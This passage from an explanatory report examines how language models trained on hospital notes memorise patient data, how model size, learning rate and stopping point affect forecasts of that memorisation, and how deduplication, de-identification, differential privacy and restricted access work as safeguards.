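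Fitting the line requires several trial models, because one small model gives little evidence of how fast memorisation grows with size. Finding no memorisation in a single trial is especially weak evidence that a large model will memorise little. If a hospital tests 300 randomly chosen patients and finds no memorised passages, the small model could still have memorised passages for about 1% of patients. A large model that memorised five times as much, as the largest Pythia model did compared with the smallest, could then have memorised passages for about 5% of patients.

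Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, forecast a different kind of average. They measured how much training on a group of passages improved a model's predictions of those passages, beyond its general improvement over the same period:

memorisation = improvement on the group − improvement on held-out passages

One study tested about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the training of each Pythia model. It estimated how strongly each model memorised text from different stages of training, and how long the effect lasted. The memorisation profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the largest model well. The profiles of the two smallest models were less predictive, possibly because those models' training was unstable.

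Lesci and colleagues compared the models' memorisation profiles by correlation, which measures whether the profiles have the same shape but ignores how high they are. The larger models memorised more strongly and for longer. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect, so a developer who had tested only that model would have seen no sign of the lasting memorisation in larger ones. The method also gives averages for groups of passages, so it cannot identify a particular patient.

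### How a lower learning rate can hide the effect of size

A small trial is hard to interpret if it differs from the full run in anything besides model size. Developers often use a lower learning rate for larger models, and experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that this can make comparisons between the two runs misleading.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on 20 to 3,268 training examples from three collections: student essays with names and contact details, artificial job applications, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers. For the medical cases, they trained the models to produce the diagnosis from the case and its identifier. They then tested memorisation by supplying only the identifier, so the models could not work out the diagnosis from the symptoms.

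They rescaled AUROC so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

score = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

One experiment on the essays compared models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters at three learning rates. Whenever all the models had the same rate, the largest memorised the most. But when the two smaller models were trained at 0.0001 and the largest at 0.00001, the largest memorised less than the smallest. Someone who saw only the second comparison might conclude that larger models are safer, when the difference came from the learning rate.

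Higher learning rates increased memorisation in all three collections. A higher rate makes a model learn faster, so the team also compared medical and essay models that had reached the same error on their training data. Those trained at higher rates had still generally memorised more, and the team could not explain why. Tirumala and colleagues had found that the learning rate generally mattered less as models grew, so this distortion may change with model size.

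When training stopped also affected the comparison. Developers often keep the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out examples. At that point, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size across the three collections, although larger models generally memorised more if training continued. Small differences in when training stopped could change leakage substantially. In two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model on the essays, held-out error was almost the same after one epoch and two, but the checkpoints selected in the two runs differed about twofold in leakage.

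The medical cases were the exception, since memorisation rose with model size at both stopping points. With 2,000 cases, models stopped at their lowest held-out error memorised little up to 410 million parameters, and the memorisation score rose only at 1 billion and 1.4 billion. Trials at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would all have suggested that a larger model was safe. With 20 cases, the score was already about 0.3 in the smallest model and 0.8 at 410 million parameters. The team ran each combination only once, and with 20 cases a score of up to 0.26 could occur by chance, so the exact sizes at which memorisation appeared are uncertain.

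### Speed and the final amount memorised

On the job applications, size mostly changed how fast the models memorised. For each of 1,000 applicants, the models had to produce a number calculated from details in the application by a rule the text never gave. All three sizes learned the easiest rule, so they had little need to memorise its numbers. None learned the harder rules, so all three memorised those numbers instead. Averaged over the rules, the scores for every size were close to 0.25 when held-out error was lowest and about 0.55 at the end of training.

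The models probably ended with similar results because even the smallest had far more capacity than the task required. A thousand four-digit numbers contain about 13,000 bits, while a model with 70 million parameters can store about 250 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Given enough epochs, a small model can catch up with larger ones on a task like this. It could not do so on a hospital's full collection of notes if the notes contained more information than it could store.

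Other evidence on speed is mixed. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added the same invented facts to the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the larger models memorised them faster. The smaller models were more likely to apply a fact about one item to others in the same category. In a trial run on hospital records, a small model might likewise give a diagnosis typical of similar patients, while a large one recalls the patient's own.

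Eichin and colleagues report that larger models forgot less but did not memorise faster. However, they tested each model on passages from its own list of memorised text. The larger models' lists probably included harder passages, which could have hidden a difference in speed.

### What a trial has to match

The table shows how common differences between a trial and the full run would affect the forecast.

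| Quantity | Difference in the trial | Forecast for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Fewer than in the full run | Too low |
| Learning rate | Higher than in the full run | Too high |
| Tokens per parameter | The same records with a smaller model | Too low |
| Repetition | Fewer copies of each patient's details | Too low |
| Prompt length | Shorter prompts than an outsider might have | Too low |

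Training every model for the same number of epochs is simplest, but a hospital that stops each model at its lowest held-out error may train different sizes for different numbers of epochs. This can make a small trial overstate the risk to unusual patients. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed a few medical cases into a large set of easier examples. A model with 160 million parameters kept improving on the easier examples for 24 epochs and strongly memorised the medical cases during that time. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters mastered the easier examples within an epoch or two and did not show this strong memorisation.

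Differences in learning rate can make the forecast too high or too low. A single small model trained at a high rate will exaggerate what a large model trained at a low rate would memorise. But if a hospital lowers the rate as its trial models get bigger, memorisation will appear to increase less with size than it would at a constant rate. The forecast will then be too low if the full run uses a higher rate than the trend assumes. The schedule also matters, since Lesci and colleagues found that text from the end of training, when the rate was low, left the strongest trace in the finished model.

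The number of tokens per parameter is harder to match. With 700 million tokens of notes, a 70-million-parameter trial model has 10 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model has 0.1. To match that ratio, the hospital would have to train the trial model on 1% of the notes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorised more of each example when trained on fewer examples, so this would bring the trial closer to the large model's situation. But a 1% sample leaves out nearly all of the patients with rare conditions.

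The hospital should draw that sample by patient. If the line about Varga's bees appears in ten of her notes, a random 1% of all notes will usually contain none of them and almost never more than one. Sampling 1% of patients instead will include either all ten or none, so text from the patients in the trial is repeated as often as it would be in the full run.

Prompts should be at least as long as the text an outsider might plausibly have. Chen and colleagues' 2024 study found that lengthening the prompt raised the number of memorised passages more in larger models than in smaller ones. A test with short prompts would therefore miss more memorised passages in the large model than in the small trial model, and understate the effect of size.

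Before relying on a forecasting method, a hospital can test it by training models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, using them to predict the memorisation rate at 1 billion, and then training a model of that size to check the prediction. If the prediction is wrong for a model only about three times larger, the hospital has no reason to trust the method for one with 10 billion parameters.

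## Whether safeguards hold up as models grow

A hospital that cannot predict what a large model will memorise can still try to limit leakage. It can remove repeated text from the notes, strip out identifiers, train in a way that limits the influence of each record, or control who uses the finished model. Most studies of these safeguards tested only one size of model, so judging whether the safeguards would work in a much larger one requires some inference.

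### Deduplication

Deduplication takes fairly little compute and reduces repeated text, one of the strongest causes of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues measured its effect on models with 1.5 billion parameters that another team had trained on C4, the web text used for T5. The developers trained one model on all of C4 and another on a version from which they had deleted any run of 50 tokens that occurred more than once. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original collection, the first model memorised 3.6% and the second memorised 1.2%.

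The benefit of removing duplicates disappeared for passages that had originally occurred more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that no program fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes of text can find every duplicate, so extra copies of the most repeated passages probably remained.

Deduplication also does not prevent repeated training on the same data. A hospital that removes every duplicate and then trains for 15 epochs still trains on each note 15 times. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models trained on a deduplicated collection memorised only slightly less than the standard ones. The developers had gone through the smaller collection one and a half times, which may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

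Near-duplicates are harder to remove, and they contribute a lot to memorisation. In the main experiment in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the researchers planted ten copies of a 100-token passage in a collection of books. One copy was exact, and the other nine each had some tokens replaced. After training GPT-Neo on the books, they ran a membership test and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same AUROC. In one run with ten tokens replaced in each altered copy, the answer was 6.36. Leaving out the exact copy, each altered copy was therefore worth:

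(6.36 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1) ≈ 0.60 of an exact copy

The average over five runs was 0.65. Copies with half their tokens replaced were worth 0.19. Paraphrases written by other language models were worth between 0.13 and 0.34, and more when they shared more wording with the original.

The researchers then searched SlimPajama, a web collection whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with about 1,000 exact copies also had roughly 4,000 near-copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each passage that differed by at most 20 edits.

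Hospital notes are likely to contain many near-duplicates, because staff often update text as they copy it forward. The 50-token rule can also miss short repeated phrases. "Keeps bees" is only a few tokens long, so all ten copies in Odile Varga's record will remain if the text around them changes at each visit.

A stricter rule would remove more copies but also much more of the record. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (2021) reports a median redundancy of 58.8% for notes at one academic medical centre in 2018. Some of that repetition is clinically useful, since a drug listed at six visits in a row indicates that the patient was still taking it. Limiting repetition within each patient's record makes more sense for privacy than deleting templates that thousands of patients share.

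Model size made little difference to how much an altered copy was worth relative to an exact one. The value was similar in GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and slightly higher in the one with 125 million. But the larger model memorised more from the same copies. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and scored how closely its output matched the rest, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one:

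| Copies in the training data | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| One exact copy and nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.209 | 0.336 |

The nine altered copies raised the score by 0.033 in the smaller model and 0.097 in the larger one. Scores varied widely between passages, so these gains are approximate. Still, they suggest that the near-duplicates a cleaning program leaves behind do more harm in a larger model.

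Larger models may also treat more texts as duplicates. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a document and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the direction of the change depended mostly on surface features such as the language, but the two changes became more similar in direction as models became more capable. If that also holds for reworded notes, a program that looks for matching words will miss repetition that affects a large model.

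Kazdan and colleagues measured the effect on training, not on leakage. Their result also seems to conflict with the finding that paraphrases contribute little, although that experiment used fairly small models and its researchers accept that larger ones might differ. The Hubble experiments give reason to take that possibility seriously, because in them an 8-billion-parameter model revealed facts from reworded biographies.

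### De-identification

Automatic tools remove most identifiers, but their accuracy varies greatly from one hospital's notes to another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on a different collection of notes found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital therefore needs to check a tool on its own records before relying on it.

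High scores can also depend on what the testers count. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a test in which a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 removed 99.2% of the characters in identifying information from 250 German clinical letters. The testers counted patients' names, dates of birth, identification numbers and addresses, but not dates of care or the names of clinicians and institutions. When the *Morpheus* researchers tested their own system for Greek text, dates of care and institutional identifiers made up 254 of the 271 items it missed.

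The reference annotations used to evaluate de-identification systems may themselves be incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports finding identifiers that both the systems and the annotations had missed. At Yale, people who checked model outputs by hand also found sensitive items that the detection software had missed.

A de-identification tool's misses matter more when they are systematic. If the tool does not recognise "Varga" as a surname, it will probably leave the name in all the notes of a patient with that name, so the model will train on it repeatedly. One defence is to replace the identifiers the tool does find with realistic invented ones, so that anyone who sees a name in the model's output cannot easily tell whether it belongs to a real patient.

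Language models may find identifiers better than older tools do, so larger models could strengthen de-identification. However, *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models used for this task, warns that incorrect de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. It also found that researchers evaluate these models inconsistently and often do not measure how much clinical information is lost.

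Removing every identifier on HIPAA's list would still leave the rest of the note. The list doesn't include ages under 90, so a hospital could share "58, type 2 diabetes, on insulin, keeps bees" with only the patient's name removed. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) had a language model match redacted notes to patients. The model identified the patient for 9% of notes even after the most effective tool they tested had masked everything it found.

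Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that better redaction cannot solve this problem, because the medical content that makes a note useful is related to who the patient is. They used a standard tool to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.

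The model predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy. Its AUROC for borough was 0.784 on redacted notes, 0.828 on the original notes and 0.586 from the diagnosis alone. Redaction therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived.

To simulate re-identification, Jiang and colleagues looked up everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At the most successful setting, this would find the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact. They assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have. But a real attacker might also know things about the patient, such as a hobby, that would narrow the search.

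Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to the 278 million people in US cities and conclude that more than 800,000 could be exposed. This does not follow, because the six facts have only a limited number of combinations:

2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760

Someone who predicted all six facts perfectly for everyone, then picked at random within each matching group, would be correct about once per group, or for at most about 5,760 people, however large the population. The risk to each person from these six facts falls as the database grows, so the hospital result cannot be scaled up in this way.

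The experiment also started from the notes themselves. If a hospital shares only a model, an outsider has to extract the text before trying to identify anyone, unless they already know enough about the patient to write a targeted prompt. Removing names makes such prompts harder to write, but *De-identification is not enough* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on de-identified notes remained vulnerable to membership inference. Having GPT-3.5 write artificial notes from key phrases in the real ones did not solve the problem either.

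Jiang and colleagues tested only the 110-million-parameter BERT, so their study does not show how the risk changes with model size. A larger model would probably predict personal details at least as well. It would also be more likely to memorise any identifiers that the de-identification tools had missed, so the same error rate could lead to more leakage.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose that *D* is a set of training records and *D′* is the same set without one of them. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models:

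Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A small ε (epsilon) means training with or without the record gives almost the same range of results. The second number, δ (delta), allows for a very small probability that the limit fails.

The usual method changes each step of training as follows:

1. The program calculates separately how each example in a batch would change the parameters. This change is called a gradient.
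2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, which is called clipping. If the limit is 1 and Varga's note produces a gradient of length 8, the program divides it by 8.
3. It adds the gradients together, then adds random noise to the total for every parameter. The amount of noise is proportional to the clipping limit.
4. It divides the result by the number of examples and updates the model.

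Clipping prevents an unusual note from having an unusually large effect, and the noise hides whether the note was in the training data. Some privacy is lost at each step, so developers add up the losses over all of training to get the final ε.

The value of ε also limits membership inference, whatever test an outsider uses:

share of training records found ≤ e^ε × share of other records falsely flagged + δ

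With false alarms held at 1%, the limits are:

| ε | Most training records that any test can find |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 0.63 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although actual leakage may be far lower than the limit.

Jagannatha and colleagues used this method to train clinical models on MIMIC-III. They clipped gradients at a length of 1, used at most 50 text samples from each patient and trained for three epochs instead of four. Most of the private models had a membership advantage below 1%, compared with up to 7% for the ordinary ones. The results for BERT show how little this had to do with the formal guarantee:

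| Noise level | ε after one epoch | Error on held-out notes after one epoch | Membership advantage in the test using attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.223 | 6.15 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.626 | 5.65 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 3.82 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | Very large | 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | Very large | 1.18 | 1.7% |
| Almost none | Very large | 0.75 | 1.6% |

BERT had an error of 3.49 on these notes before any hospital training and 0.59 after one epoch of ordinary training. The two models with a strong privacy guarantee were therefore worse at predicting hospital text than BERT was before hospital training. The models that improved on that BERT had values of ε so large that the guarantee was meaningless.

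Leakage was low even with almost no noise, so clipping, the limit on samples per patient and the shorter training probably account for much of the reduction. This is encouraging for hospitals, because those measures reduce accuracy much less than heavy noise does. But Jagannatha and colleagues did not compare the models' errors with those of a reference model, a method that later proved much more effective against clinical BERT, so their private models may leak more than the tests showed.

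The guarantee in these experiments also protects a text sample, not a patient. If a patient contributes *k* samples, the formula that Jagannatha and colleagues cite replaces ε with *k*ε and δ with *k*e^((*k*−1)ε)δ. They set δ to one in a million. For a patient with 50 samples, even the model with the most noise has:

ε = 50 × 0.223 ≈ 11

δ = 50 × e^(49 × 0.223) × 0.000001 ≈ 2.8

Since δ is a probability, a value above 1 means this formula gives the patient no guarantee. Repetition causes the same problem, and Carlini and colleagues note that differential privacy does not prevent models from memorising highly duplicated text. To protect patients, a hospital has to treat all of a patient's text as one record and clip its combined effect. Even then, the guarantee would not cover what a relative's notes reveal about that patient.

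Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, came closer to this by merging each patient's radiology reports before training. They fine-tuned small models to label reports with findings such as pneumonia or a fracture, using LoRA to reduce the number of parameters that needed noise. On MIMIC chest X-ray reports, private training with ε = 10 reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.90 for LoRA without privacy and 0.96 for ordinary fine-tuning.

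Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from LoRA, and the noise added little to it. But ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee, and labelling reports is much easier than writing notes. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, conclude that stronger privacy often makes medical models substantially less accurate. They recommend judging the loss by whether the model is still safe for its clinical task, since even a small drop in a general score may make the model unusable.

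A given ε provides the same privacy guarantee for a model of any size, but meeting it can reduce accuracy more in a larger model. Training adds noise to every parameter's update, and the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At a noise level of 1, the noise is about 10,500 times the clipping limit for BERT and 105,000 times for the largest T5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose models with 11 million to 41.7 million parameters partly for this reason.

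Xuechen Li and colleagues found in 2021 that larger pretrained models generally performed better than smaller ones when fine-tuned with differential privacy. A model already trained on the language needs only modest changes to learn a new task, so it can tolerate more of the noise that this method adds during training.

Training privately from scratch takes much more computation. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from its training data, there was no sign that it had memorised the next 50. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

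*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that differentially private training works best with much smaller models and much larger batches than ordinary training. Noise is added once per batch, so a larger batch spreads it over more examples. A web company can fill these batches with new text, but a hospital has to reuse the same patients' records, which weakens the privacy guarantee faster.

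A per-sequence guarantee would not be enough for hospital records either. MIMIC-III has about 15,000 tokens per patient, or roughly 15 sequences of VaultGemma's length. An ε of 2 per sequence would become about 30 for the average patient, which is too high to be a useful limit.

### Restricted access

Restricting access limits who can look for what a model has memorised, but the model still contains it. A hospital can release the parameters to approved researchers who sign an agreement, as Lehman and Johnson did with Clinical-T5. Alternatively, it can keep the parameters private and let people send queries, which lets it monitor use and blocks tests that need the parameters. Those tests were the most effective ones in Jagannatha and colleagues' experiments.

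Carlini and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts would make extraction harder. This would help against someone who has a long passage from a patient's record, but it would have done little to protect the patients in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, whose appointment details were enough to reveal diagnoses.

A hospital cannot reliably recall a model's parameters after releasing them, and attacks improve over time. The stronger membership test on clinical BERT came only a year after Lehman and colleagues recovered very little from the model. A larger model that seems safe on release might likewise have memorised far more than its developers could detect.

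There are also strong reasons to share models. Smaller hospitals may not have enough records to train a good model, and sharing a model exposes less than sharing the notes. Sharing also lets outside researchers test a model, which is how they found the stronger attack on clinical BERT. If hospitals keep every model to themselves, patients have to rely on the hospitals' own tests. Giving approved researchers access preserves much of this benefit without making the parameters public.

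US law gives hospitals little guidance. Jagannatha and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that neither HIPAA nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explicitly addressed leakage from released model files. HIPAA may allow a hospital that trains on properly de-identified notes to release the model regardless of what it has memorised, but *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) notes that other legal, ethical or institutional limits may still apply. If the notes contained names, it is less clear whether the model's parameters count as protected health information.

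In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, using means they are reasonably likely to use. Otherwise, the GDPR can apply to the model itself.

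This approach makes leakage tests legally important. A small model might count as anonymous while a larger one trained on the same records does not. A model's status could also change as attacks improve, so a hospital would need to repeat its tests after release.

England's Foresight project drew objections even though access to its data and model was tightly restricted. Researchers trained Foresight to predict medical events from the de-identified records of about 57 million people. They worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the model was to stay there. In June 2025, NHS England paused the project's data processing after doctors' organisations objected that they had not been properly consulted about its use of general practice data collected for COVID-19 research.

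The dispute was about whether the researchers had permission to use the data for this purpose, a question that access controls could not settle. The right leakage test also depends on the training data. Almost everyone in England was in Foresight's dataset, so learning that Varga's record was included would reveal very little about her. A useful test would measure whether someone who already knew part of her history could use the model to learn the rest.
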